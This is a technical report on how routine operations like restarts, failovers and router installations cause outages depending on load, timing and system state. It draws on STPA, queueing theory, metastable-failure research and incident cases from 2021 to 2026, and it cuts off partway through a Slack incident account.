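# When safe actions cause outages: load, timing and system state in live production systems, and what AI agents would need to know

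## What does it mean for a safe action to do harm in context?

A production system is a live computer system that real users depend on, such as the one behind an email service or a payments network. Engineers change these systems all the time, and most changes do no harm. But some outages begin with a step that had worked many times before, such as a restart or a shift of traffic between data centres. The step did damage this time because the system was busier than usual, halfway through maintenance, or holding data that nobody expected. Companies now let AI agents take such steps too. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal.

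### How people and programs change a live system

A typical service runs as many identical copies of one program, called instances, and a load balancer divides incoming requests among them. In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Hilton (2017), a reliability engineer at Google, describes how engineers upgrade a service by stopping each instance and restarting it with the new version while monitoring software measures traffic and errors. If errors climb, they return to the earlier version (a rollback). Many companies first apply a change to a small part of the system and compare that part with the rest (a canary release). Hilton adds that live traffic tends to surprise engineers even after diligent testing.

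An "action" here is any step that alters a production system, such as a software deployment, a restart, a traffic shift, the addition or removal of machines, a settings change or a deletion. Large companies take many such actions. Meta's deployment tool, Conveyor, performs over 100,000 deployments a week across more than 10,000 services, according to a talk summary from @Scale. If one deployment in 100,000 ran while the system was in the wrong state, this would happen about once a week at Meta. The paper *Conveyor*, by Grubic, Wang and colleagues, reports that 97% of Meta's deployment pipelines for services in containers, a standard packaging for programs, run without manual intervention.

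Human operators, often called site reliability engineers, still handle most emergencies, using scripts for the repetitive parts. AI agents have started to do some of the work of both the operators and the scripts. Microsoft offers an agent for its Azure cloud that restarts services and scales resources, and contrasts it with scripts, which run the same action "regardless of context". In Review mode, a person approves each change the agent makes to the infrastructure, while in Autonomous mode the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. A similar product from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, proposes an exact operation with rollback steps, waits for approval, and checks that the action is safe to apply before running it.

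An example in Microsoft's documentation shows why such a check is hard to do well. At 3:47 a.m., memory use on a service is at 94% and rising. The agent finds no recent deployment, retrieves a record of a similar incident in January that a restart resolved, and recommends a restart. The January success supports that recommendation, but it is evidence about the system as it was then. The agent's explanation doesn't mention how much traffic the service is carrying now or whether anything else could carry it during the restart. A restart is probably safe at that hour, but the same three pieces of evidence would also support one at noon, when the service may be carrying more traffic.

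### A counterfactual test

Context-dependent harm is harm from an action that would have been harmless in the same system under a different load, at a different time or in a different state. The action must be identical in both cases, with the same command and the same parameters.

System state here means everything about a system at a given moment that affects what an action will do, including load, spare capacity, running maintenance, settings and stored data. The alternative state used in the test has to be one that the system passes through in ordinary running, such as a quiet night or a day with no maintenance under way. Otherwise almost any action would pass, since even deleting a customer database is harmless if the database happens to be empty.

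A little notation makes the consequences easier to see. Write *a* for the action, *s* for the state, and *h(a, s)* for the harm that results, counted for instance in failed user requests. Load and time of day are parts of *s*. Let *ε* be the amount of harm that the operator tolerates from routine work. An action did context-dependent harm in state *s₁* if

*h(a, s₁) > ε*, while *h(a, s₀) ≤ ε* for some ordinary state *s₀*.

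People usually call an action safe as though *h* depended on *a* alone. A passing test shows only that *h(a, s₀)* is small for the state *s₀* in which the test ran, but it encourages this habit because it seems to establish a fact about the action itself. Applying the result to another state *s₁* also requires showing that the two states do not differ in any way that matters to this action. A hundred uneventful restarts at three in the morning add less evidence than they seem to, because they all measure *h* in nearly the same state.

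Testing in more states can prevent only some of these outages. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a Google Calendar outage that happened despite plenty of testing. The tests had not followed the same path as real use, so they didn't help engineers judge how the change would behave. Better tests would have closed that gap, but the number of possible states is a harder problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), studies overloads that keep themselves going after their trigger has gone. It concludes that finding a system's weak points by testing alone is infeasible, because settings and loads combine in too many ways. It proposes searching the combinations with mathematical models, which give answers in seconds, and reserving stress tests on the real system, which take hours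 or more, for the few that look dangerous. This search covers only the variables that someone thought to put in the models.

### Ten servers and one restart

Suppose ten identical servers share a service's traffic evenly, and each can handle 100 requests a second. An operator takes one server out to restart it. The load balancer spreads that server's traffic over the other nine.

When the operator runs the command at 60% load, the service is receiving 600 requests a second. The nine remaining servers carry 66.7 each, and users notice nothing. When the operator runs the same command at 92% load, the service is receiving 920 requests a second, and the nine servers would have to carry 102.2 each, which is more than they can handle.

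If *n* servers run at a fraction *ρ* of their capacity and *k* of them go offline, the load on each remaining server becomes *ρn/(n − k)* of its capacity. They can handle this load only if *ρ* is at most *(n − k)/n*. When one server out of ten goes offline, the limit is 90%. A system's headroom is the gap between its load and its capacity. The restart is harmless as long as the headroom beforehand is at least one server's capacity, here 100 requests a second.

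Load is only one part of the system's state. If a colleague has already taken another server out for maintenance, the restart leaves eight running, and the limit drops to 80%.

| Total traffic, as a share of ten servers' capacity | Load on each server after the restart, nine left | Load on each server after the restart, eight left |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 80% | 88.9% | 100% |
| 85% | 94.4% | 106.3% |
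| 92% | 102.2% | 115% |

In the 85% row, an operator who looks at the traffic graph, remembers the 90% limit and goes ahead will cause an overload if the graph doesn't show the colleague's maintenance.

An excess of 2% can bring a service down. If the servers rejected the surplus and kept serving the rest, about one request in fifty would fail, but many real servers do worse. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example in which one group of servers handles 1,000 requests a second until a second group fails and the load on the first rises to 1,200. The first group runs out of resources and begins to crash or miss deadlines, and its rate of successful requests falls well below 1,000. The load balancer may then send the traffic elsewhere and overload the next group, all within a couple of minutes.

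Operators can add spare capacity so that a restart is harmless in more system states. Google's guide gives the example of a service with a peak load of 19,000 requests a second, running on clusters that each fail at 5,000. Four clusters could carry the peak, but Google recommends about six so that the service survives the loss of two. A restart can still do harm in some states, and Google warns that capacity planning alone does not prevent cascading failures.

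### Unsafe control actions

Safety engineers in aviation and other industries met the same problem earlier and developed terms for it. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, a method for finding hazards in a design before an accident happens. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every component works as specified. In STPA, a controller, which may be a person or a program, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.

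In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". Their running example is an aircraft's automatic brake. They write that an analyst can't tell whether the command to brake is unsafe without knowing the context, because the command is necessary on landing but dangerous during take-off. They add that engineers would never build an action into a system if it were always unsafe. Every action that a designer made available is therefore harmless in some context, and the analyst has to identify the contexts in which it does harm.

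The method sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds, a list that Leveson and Thomas describe as provably complete. The same list works for production systems. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop that MIT and Google staff taught that March, applies it to the rollback, which engineers often regard as their safest move. Walcer and colleagues give an example of bad timing. In March 2022 Google removed a field from a payments database after deleting every use of it from the code. But one part of the system received new versions slowly, so the live service was still using the field, and customers could not complete payments.

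| Kind | Aircraft brake, after Leveson and Thomas | Production system |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No braking during the landing roll | Engineer does not roll back a version that is corrupting data (Thomas and colleagues) |
| Given when harmful | Braking during a normal take-off | Engineer rolls back to a version that does not fit the current database layout (Thomas and colleagues) |
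| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too late after touchdown | Engineer removes a database field before the live system has stopped using it (Walcer and colleagues) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Engineer halts a rollback partway, and some servers keep the faulty version (Thomas and colleagues) |

To cover the first row, we have to extend the notation slightly so that *a* in *h(a, s)* can be "do nothing". This is sensible because an operator's decision not to restart a failing server also has consequences.

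Leveson and Thomas also say that the context in an unsafe control action must be the system's true condition, not the controller's belief about it. In the notation, harm depends on the real *s*, but whoever acts has only an estimate of it. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google, describes a 2021 outage there that resulted from this difference. The paper appeared in December 2024 in the magazine of USENIX, an association for computing professionals. Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources, and a program called the quota rightsizer trims the quotas of services that consistently use less than their share. Trimming is routine and saves money. But the rightsizer received figures that understated one critical service's usage, so it computed a quota far below what the service needed. The system held the cut for several weeks so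 that someone could object. Nobody did, because the system sent no notice of the pending change, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

The rightsizer's calculation worked as designed throughout. Engineers had paid a good deal of attention to that calculation but understood less well how usage figures reached it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report finding the same pattern as they analysed more systems. For those weeks the system was in what STPA calls a hazard state. No harm had occurred yet, and there was plenty of time to prevent it.

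Google has since applied STPA to some of its most complex systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that these analyses found hundreds of hazardous scenarios and took engineer-weeks each. Thomas and colleagues describe one analysis that took 26 engineer-hours and found seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved and was ready to ship. Both accounts come from people who use and teach the method, and neither gives a figure for what an ordinary design review would have caught in the same systems. They do establish that people who look systematically can find some context-dependent hazards in advance. Google has evidently decided that the effort is worthwhile, since *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on safety engineering that opens with the question of major outages in which no component fails.

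### Where the category ends

A lot of harm in production depends little on context. A new version that crashes whenever it starts does damage at any load and any hour. Here *h* is large for every *s*, so a test in almost any state will expose the fault. Attacks are a separate matter because the remedy is mostly to control who can act on the system. An attacker may still choose a busy hour, and the attack might even pass the counterfactual test.

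Commands that are destructive almost anywhere, such as erasing a live database that has no backup, also fall outside this definition. For AI agents, a ban by name suits these commands because their harm barely varies with the system's state, but it would be useless for restarts, which operators need every day. Microsoft's agent, for example, refuses all delete and remove commands but will run a restart with approval, or without it in Autonomous mode. Even the harm from a deletion can depend on the system's state, as the payments outage showed, since removing a field that nothing uses is routine maintenance.

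The hard case is the latent defect, a fault that has no effect until particular conditions occur. On 12 May 2021 Fastly, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of other sites, began deploying software that contained a bug. The bug had no visible effect until 8 June, when a customer changed its own settings and 85% of Fastly's network began returning errors. Rockwell, writing for Fastly in *Summary of June 8 outage*, acknowledges that the customer's change was valid. Google had a comparable outage on 12 June 2025. According to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025), new code had passed through a region-by-region rollout without the faulty part ever running, because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. A change of that kind, with fields left blank by mistake, then spread worldwide within seconds, and the programs that read it crashed repeatedly.

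These cases are arguably ordinary bugs. Fastly's customer did nothing wrong, the fix was to correct the code, and talk of "context" might seem to excuse whoever wrote it. The category could also become too broad, since many of the faults that survive testing in large software appear only under an unusual combination of state and input.

The argument for including them is based on what the person about to act can know. On 8 June, neither the customer nor Fastly could see the bug. From their position, the situation was the same as that of the operator at 85% load who doesn't know about the colleague's maintenance. In both cases, the step was correct, but a fact about the system's condition made it harmful. The customer's change also passes the counterfactual test, because the deployed software is part of the state and the same change would have been harmless without the bug. The deployment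 of 12 May passes too, because it ran for almost four weeks without an outage.

In this report, a latent defect therefore counts as a source of context-dependent harm if it causes harm only under particular conditions. A fault that appears in ordinary use as soon as it goes live does not count. Each latent defect is mentioned in the account of its outage, so readers who prefer a stricter definition can exclude those cases. Doing so will affect estimates of how many outages belong to the category.

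## What caused the Microsoft 365, air traffic and Workday outages of November 2026?

In mid-November 2026, a run of outages at large organisations reached the national news. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine between 12 and 17 November, at organisations from Apple to United Airlines, and notes that press coverage tied none of them to an attack. Bank executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) blamed security patches, although Hochstein found explicit reporting of patch work only for the NSA's own incident. The three outages most relevant here hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, and Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software. Microsoft's outage, like Fastly's in 2021, came from a latent defect, but it was triggered by high server load rather than an unusual setting.

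### How the Microsoft 365 outage unfolded

Microsoft 365 is a subscription bundle of office software, and Exchange Online is its email service. When someone opens a mailbox, the request first reaches a gateway server, which accepts the connection and passes the request to other machines.

In July 2026 Microsoft gave these gateways a software update it had written specially for them. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report of 15 November, reports that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a defect that caused lock contention inside a Windows process. A lock lets only one part of a program use a shared piece of data at a time, so that two parts don't overwrite each other's work. The others have to wait, and if many want the same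 lock at once, the machine can spend more and more of its effort managing the queue. On the gateways, the contention used up processor time and memory until a server stopped responding.

The load tests missed this because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores, the parts of a processor that work in parallel. Lock contention gets worse with more cores because more parts of the program compete for the same lock, so Microsoft's newer gateways were more exposed than the machines it had tested. Testing on weaker hardware is normally a cautious choice, since software that can handle the load there should also handle it on faster machines.

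According to Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, three conditions together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams (Microsoft's chat and meetings service) had shifted its traffic onto the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. The disruption began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November (11:20 a.m. in New York and 8:20 a.m. in California).

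The preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14% of the gateway servers, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more than usual before any Teams traffic arrived. According to Constantin, the preliminary report attributed the shortage to an unrelated issue from the day before. The final report attributed it to planned maintenance. Both could be true if the maintenance began on 11 November, but the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because an operator can check a calendar for planned maintenance but can detect an unexpected loss of machines only from a live count.

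When the first gateways stopped responding, the service automatically moved their traffic to others that still worked. This is the right response when one machine breaks, because machines usually fail independently and the others have spare capacity. But the other gateways ran the same defective software, and the extra traffic pushed them towards the same failure. By the preliminary report's figures, the failure peaked within two hours, with more than 80% of the servers unresponsive. If all the traffic had kept coming, each remaining server would have faced at least five times its normal share.

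Restarting the servers did not help at first because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back, a form of self-sustaining overload. Microsoft acknowledged that its automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, lists a failed containment system among the causes, along with the dormant bug and the reduced capacity.

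Engineers also could not quickly reverse the defect with a rollback, through "flighting" (Microsoft's term for releasing a change to one group at a time) or with a feature flag, a switch that turns one piece of code on or off. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published an abridged version of the preliminary report, explained that this was because the defect was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier behaviour. A rollback is easiest just after a release, but this defect had no noticeable effect until months later.

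365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives the times from the final report, which show that users were affected for 23 hours and 50 minutes, until 16:10 UTC on Friday. That matches the preliminary figure. Microsoft declared the incident resolved twelve hours later, after it had cleared a backlog of email. Redmond (2026) reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his own email started to arrive again sooner, after nearly 18 hours.

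Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) said on 16 November that no email was lost. But the final report later acknowledged that some messages never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

Microsoft's promised repairs run into 2027, and 365Fanatic notes that some have no date yet. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) describes a company-wide drive to overhaul how Microsoft prevents and responds to major failures. The emergency update already fixed this defect, so the longer programme's value depends on whether it limits the spread of the next one. Microsoft has insisted that AI did not cause the outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026).

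### Three conditions within normal limits

In its final report, Microsoft states that the three conditions in combination are normally "within normal operating parameters" and would not have disrupted the service without the defect. So even an operator who had correctly added up the effects of the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the time of day on 12 November, instead of checking each one separately, and compared the total with the documented limit would have gone ahead.

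A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. There are 100 gateways, and one unit of traffic is the amount a healthy gateway can carry. Email traffic is 40 units at a quiet hour and 60 at the peak, and Teams adds 10. Maintenance removes 14 gateways, close to the real share. In this example, the defect makes a gateway fail at 75% of its rated capacity, and nobody knows this.

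| Conditions present | Traffic | Gateways running | Load on each gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak only | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Maintenance and Teams, at a quiet hour | 50 | 86 | 58% |
| Peak and maintenance | 60 | 86 | 70% |
| Peak and Teams | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Peak, maintenance and Teams | 70 | 86 | 81% |

Any two of the conditions leave every gateway at 70% load or below. All three together bring the load to 81%, which is comfortably below the rated limit but above the 75% at which gateways actually fail. At that real limit, 86 gateways can carry only 64.5 units, 5.5 short of the 70 required, although their rated capacity implies 16 gateways' worth of headroom. Carrying 70 units would take 94 working gateways, and each failure increases the shortfall.

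The arithmetic is the same as in the ten-server restart, except that the operator in that example knew how much load each server could carry. Live measurements give the traffic and the number of running servers. Operators estimate *c*, the load at which one server fails, from tests and past experience, and a software update can lower *c* without changing anything on their screens. The real defect may not have behaved like a fixed threshold, but in Microsoft's account, too, the readings looked ordinary while the assumed limit was no longer correct.

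Many operators use a precondition check, a test of the system's state that must pass immediately before an action is carried out. The check usually compares live readings with limits like *c*. If Microsoft's statement is right, such a check would have passed on 12 November even if every reading had been accurate, and more monitoring of traffic and capacity would not have changed the result.

Other questions might have helped, such as when engineers last measured the limit, and on what system. Microsoft had tested the July software mainly on machines with fewer cores than its newer gateways, and this difference was visible in its records. An operator can look for such a difference without knowing that a bug exists.

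It would also have helped to know whether the gateways had ever been in this combined state since the July update. They had been through at least fourteen working weeks of North American peaks, so the peak alone was familiar. But if the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the peak had never coincided at this intensity on the new version, operators had never seen the state that the designers considered normal. An operator could reasonably go slowly when entering a permitted but untried state, for instance by moving Teams traffic in steps and watching the gateways after each one. That works only if the move can wait, and a failover, which moves work from one set of machines to another, often can't, because users of the first service may be cut off in the meantime.

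A stricter rule, such as one against failover onto gateways that are short of machines during a weekday peak, would also have prevented the outage, but that rule is easy to choose in hindsight. A service with twenty conditions that may each be present or absent has 190 possible pairs of conditions and 1,140 sets of three. An operator who forbade every untried combination could rarely do anything, including urgent repairs.

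Microsoft's description of the day as normal is plausible, though the company has an interest in it because it puts the blame on one bug rather than on the decision to run with fewer machines at a busy hour. Google's guidance gives the example of a service with six clusters that can lose two, a third of its capacity, and still handle peak load. A service built to that standard should survive losing 14%, though the Teams traffic would have used up some of the margin.

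On Microsoft's account, the shift of Teams traffic passes the counterfactual test. If the trigger was the combination of conditions, the same shift would have been harmless on a quiet night or with all the gateways running. The planned maintenance passes for the same reason. The July update also passes, because it ran for more than three months before it caused any harm. However, calling the trigger a combination doesn't quite prove that each part was necessary. Only an experiment on the defective version could show that any two of the conditions were safe. Readers who exclude latent defects from the category would exclude this outage.

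### A new router in Arkansas

The next day, Friday 13 November, the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. The FAA's question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, reports that the technical problem occurred at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and describes the order as a precaution. According to AiSeek's *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights* (2026), an automated digest of news reports, communications and radar had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, and the stop lasted until 8:15 p.m.

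Much of the harm to travellers therefore came from a precaution, the FAA's decision to hold aircraft on the ground rather than let more of them take off while controllers' equipment was unreliable. This makes the harm harder to measure, because we don't know how much harm the alternative would have caused. The number of flights affected is also uncertain. AiSeek gives about 18,000 disrupted flights, while Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, gives nearly 20,000 cancellations plus thousands of delays. Cancelled flights are a subset of disrupted ones, so the two figures can't both be right if they cover the same period.

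The trouble spread through the FAA's telecommunications network. Hochstein reports 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. That is not much traffic for a large web service, but a connection attempt is a different kind of work from a web request, and much of the equipment receiving the attempts was old. EconoTimes' *FAA to Reassess Remote Equipment Work After U.S. Flight Halt* (2026) reports the FAA's explanation that the surge destabilised ageing network equipment. A fault at one remote site thus had a blast radius (the part of a system that one action can affect) covering most of the country.

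The cause is less certain, and the published explanation has changed several times. The FAA first investigated two sites, one in Arkansas and one in Texas, according to AirNav Radar's *FAA Investigates Arkansas and Texas Sites After Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Attention then settled on a new router, a device that directs traffic through a network, in El Dorado, Arkansas. On 16 November, King's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reported that the router had been misconfigured and so sent more data than slower, older systems could handle.

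L3Harris, the contractor that operates the network, made a statement on 30 November. In its summary the next day, AiSeek no longer blamed a misconfiguration, but described an incompatibility between two router models, made worse by the circuit's recent change from copper to optical fibre. One plausible reason is that a slower copper line would have held back some of the flood.

Also on 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford testified to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that he attributed the outage to a faulty fibre line in El Dorado combined with a "forced" installation of a router. All these later accounts include the installation, but they disagree on what else had to be wrong, and the counterfactual test depends on that.

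| Explanation | Would the same installation have been harmless in another ordinary state? |
|---|---|
| Misconfigured router (King) | Probably not, since the settings would have been wrong on any day |
| Incompatible router models and a recent move to fibre (AiSeek) | Probably, if the older circuit or a compatible router had been in place |
| Faulty fibre line and a forced installation (Aero Crew News) | Probably, if the line had been sound |

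If King's early account is correct, this was an ordinary mistake with enormous consequences. The two later explanations make it a case of context-dependent harm, and they deserve more weight because investigators had more time by then. EconoTimes reports that the FAA had already installed more than 60 routers from the same manufacturer, Juniper, and that it disabled a function on them after the outage. Those installations had not stopped flights nationwide, which suggests that something about El Dorado was different. This evidence isn't conclusive, because installing a router at another site, perhaps with other settings, is not strictly the same action.

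The FAA's decision to disable the function also implies that the hazard extended beyond El Dorado. If the routers shared a function that could flood the network under certain conditions, the 60 uneventful installations were weak evidence that the next one would be safe, just as a hundred restarts at three in the morning are weak evidence that a restart is safe at a busy hour.

The FAA also stopped installing new routers and said it would review the timing of work at remote sites. Better timing can reduce harm even if failure remains just as likely. The same flood at 3 a.m. would presumably have destabilised the same equipment, but far fewer flights would have been waiting to depart. The FAA outage therefore depended less on context than Microsoft's, where the same shift of traffic at a quiet hour should have caused no failure at all. The FAA case would meet the formal definition on timing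 alone only if the harm at night fell below what the agency tolerates from routine work. A loss of stable communications at 17 control centres would almost certainly exceed that level.

It is also unclear whether the technicians could have waited. If "forced" means that the faulty line left them no choice, the installation was a repair, and waiting until night would also have been risky. A rule restricting such work to quiet hours would then need an exception for urgent repairs, when the network may be in its least familiar condition.

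### Workday's recovery site

Workday's outage, also on 13 November, involved its disaster-recovery site, a standby copy of the system meant to take over if the main one fails. Hochstein reports that services at this site unexpectedly wrote to the production databases and left the data inconsistent. He found no public report from Workday and relied on accounts from others. One of these, in the trade publication UC Today, attributed the loss of payroll and timekeeping to a backup test. If that is right, the harm seems to have depended on the connection between the two systems and not on load, because the backup test would have been harmless if the standby services had been unable to write to live data. The outage passes the counterfactual test if Workday normally keeps the two systems apart and something had changed that day. If the standby site could always write to production, the backup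 test was dangerous whenever Workday ran it, and the fault lay in the design.

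## Why can the same action be harmless at low load and ruinous at high load?

The calculation for the ten-server restart gives the traffic level at which nine servers run out of capacity. But users can notice delays below that level, and if traffic exceeds it, the system may stay down even after the tenth server returns.

### Delays near full capacity

Requests arrive at uneven intervals, and some take longer to serve than others. Even a server with capacity to spare therefore has moments when several requests arrive together and some must wait. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has one server, random arrivals, random service times and no limit on the queue. If the server can complete *μ* requests a second and *λ* arrive, the mean response time, including the wait, is

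*T = 1/(μ − λ)* seconds, provided that *λ* is less than *μ*.

The difference *μ − λ* is the headroom, and halving it doubles the response time. We can roughly approximate the ten servers as one large server with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second. The restart reduces that capacity to 900.

| Arrivals per second | Mean response time before the restart | Mean response time during the restart |
|---|---|---|
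| 600 | 2.5 ms | 3.3 ms |
| 800 | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| 850 | 6.7 ms | 20 ms |
| 890 | 9.1 ms | 100 ms |
| 920 | 12.5 ms | Grows without limit |

The restart adds less than 1 ms to response time at 600 arrivals a second. At 920, it leaves the system with no stable response time, even though the 12.5 ms response time an operator would have seen beforehand looks healthy.

If 920 requests arrive each second and the nine remaining servers can handle only 900, the queue grows by 20 requests a second. After a ten-minute restart, 12,000 requests are waiting, and a new request waits over 13 seconds. Once the tenth server is back, the service can handle 80 more requests a second than arrive, so it clears the backlog in two and a half minutes.

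So in this model the trouble ends soon after the restart finishes. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) point out that such a queue either drains in time proportional to its length or keeps growing if arrivals exceed capacity. It can't get stuck at a load it normally handles. They think this partly explains why queueing theorists gave little attention to systems that do get stuck.

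### How retries prolong an overload

The simple queue leaves out how clients, the programs that send the requests, behave. A client usually waits for a fixed time, called the timeout, and then tries again. This works well when a fault is brief or affects one machine. But AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish", because a client that retries uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. In an overload, retries join the queue as new work while the server may still be working on requests that clients have abandoned.

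Suppose that clients of the ten servers wait one second for a response before retrying, up to three times. During the restart at 920 requests a second, the backlog reaches 900 requests after 45 seconds, which is one second's work for nine servers. After that, a typical request times out before the service answers it. If the restart takes 30 seconds, the service clears the backlog within eight seconds of the tenth server's return. If it takes several minutes, retries can turn each original request into four, pushing demand towards 3,680 requests a second, while the service can handle only 1,000 even after the tenth server returns.

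If every timed-out attempt uses as much capacity as a successful one, the service now recovers only when original demand falls below 250 requests a second, a quarter of its capacity. The operator would have to turn away 73% of the traffic the service handled comfortably before the restart.

Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this kind of outage a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). They distinguish three states. In the stable state, load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload without help. In the vulnerable state, the system handles its load, but a temporary overload can put it in the failed state. In the failed state, it stays overloaded and does very little useful work. A trigger starts the overload, and a feedback loop called the sustaining effect, here the retries, keeps it going after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021),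 an engineer at AWS, praised the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

In the example, the service is stable below 250 requests a second and vulnerable from 250 to 1,000. At 600, one restart does no harm, but losing five servers could start the same loop.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that the safe load is the system's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the work or shrink the capacity. If clients retry without limit, that factor has no upper bound, so no load is safe.

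This rule guarantees recovery below the threshold, but a system above it may also recover. Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and receives 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and three retries. They raised the load to 20 for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after the load returned to 9.5. The rule puts the safe load at 2.5, yet the simulated server recovered quickly when they cut arrivals to 8. The figure of 250 is also a worst case. The real threshold depends on how much capacity the failed attempts waste, which an operator may not know during an outage.

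### Why operators run vulnerable systems

Under that worst-case assumption, the service would need about 37 servers instead of ten to be stable at 920 requests a second. Most operators would rather pay for fewer servers and accept some risk.

A cache is a fast store of answers that a program has recently looked up. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000. If the cache fails at full load, the database receives ten times what it can handle, and its answers arrive too late to refill the cache. The overload can then continue even without retries. Luu and Yue (2022) list twelve incidents at Twitter between 2012 and 2022, all in the company's two highest severity classes, that engineers attributed at least partly to caches.

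Aleksey Charapko, who worked on both papers that developed the theory, defends the practice in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (2024). He argues that it is sometimes impossible to avoid the vulnerable state altogether. He recommends designing systems to tolerate common triggers and protecting the parts that operators can't enlarge quickly, such as databases.

Some operators do keep their systems in the stable state. One database cluster in Huang and colleagues' collection of incidents ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity. It had a large load spike and a wave of retries, but recovered without help when the spike ended, after about ten minutes. The drawback was that most of the cluster sat idle on ordinary days.

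Vulnerability is also a matter of degree. Huang and colleagues tested this by freezing a small Java program for various lengths of time while requests kept arriving. At high request rates, even a short freeze left the program stuck, while at low rates it mostly recovered unless the freeze was very long. With more memory, the program could survive higher loads and longer freezes.

### Metastable failures in public incident reports

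To see how widespread these failures are, Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public post-incident reports for cases where a temporary trigger was followed by extra work that kept the system down. Their table lists 21, including four of AWS's fifteen major outages in the preceding decade. The paper's abstract gives the total as 22, apparently because it includes an incident at Twitter that the researchers studied using internal data.

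About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, a category that includes faulty configuration changes and latent bugs. About 35% of the incidents involved a load spike, and 45% had more than one trigger, as in the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted over three days.

Routine work set off several of these failures. In one, operators were restarting the servers of a Cassandra database in turn for maintenance. Each restarted server had to catch up on the data it had missed, and the other servers had to help it while carrying extra load. In another, at AWS in December 2021, a planned capacity expansion triggered a latent bug that flooded the network.

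The 21 cases are 3.5% of the reports searched, but this is a poor estimate of the share of all outages that are metastable. Companies choose which incidents to write up publicly, and their reports often omit the details needed to recognise a feedback loop. Huang and colleagues mark several of their cases as only plausible. They also count the lightly loaded cluster that recovered without help, though by their definition this was not a metastable failure.

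The evidence from Twitter is better because the researchers had internal measurements. Engineers ran a peak load test, a common exercise, on a busy day. The service was mature and had been stress-tested regularly for years. This time the extra requests filled its memory, so it spent more time on garbage collection, which finds and frees memory that is no longer needed. That left less processor time for handling requests, so even more of them piled up in memory.

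Operators began reducing load about 35 minutes after the peak. Even after traffic fell more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, garbage collection remained unusually heavy and requests kept failing. The success rate returned to its target only after operators restarted the service. The feedback reduced capacity instead of multiplying requests, so a limit on retries would not have removed the cause.

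### Slack, 22 February 2022

Slack, a workplace messaging service, had an outage in 2022 that involved an emptied cache, an overloaded database and retries. *Slack's Incident on 2-22-22* (Nolan, 2022) is an account by the engineer who led the response.

Slack's engineers were upgrading Consul, software that keeps a directory of working servers. Every server runs a Consul agent, a small program with no AI in it. They upgraded a quarter of the servers at a time and restarted the agents slowly, one after another, to avoid a wave of restarts. The first two steps had gone well the week before. The third was under way on 22 February as traffic reached its daily peak, and users began reporting problems just after 6 a.m. Pacific time.

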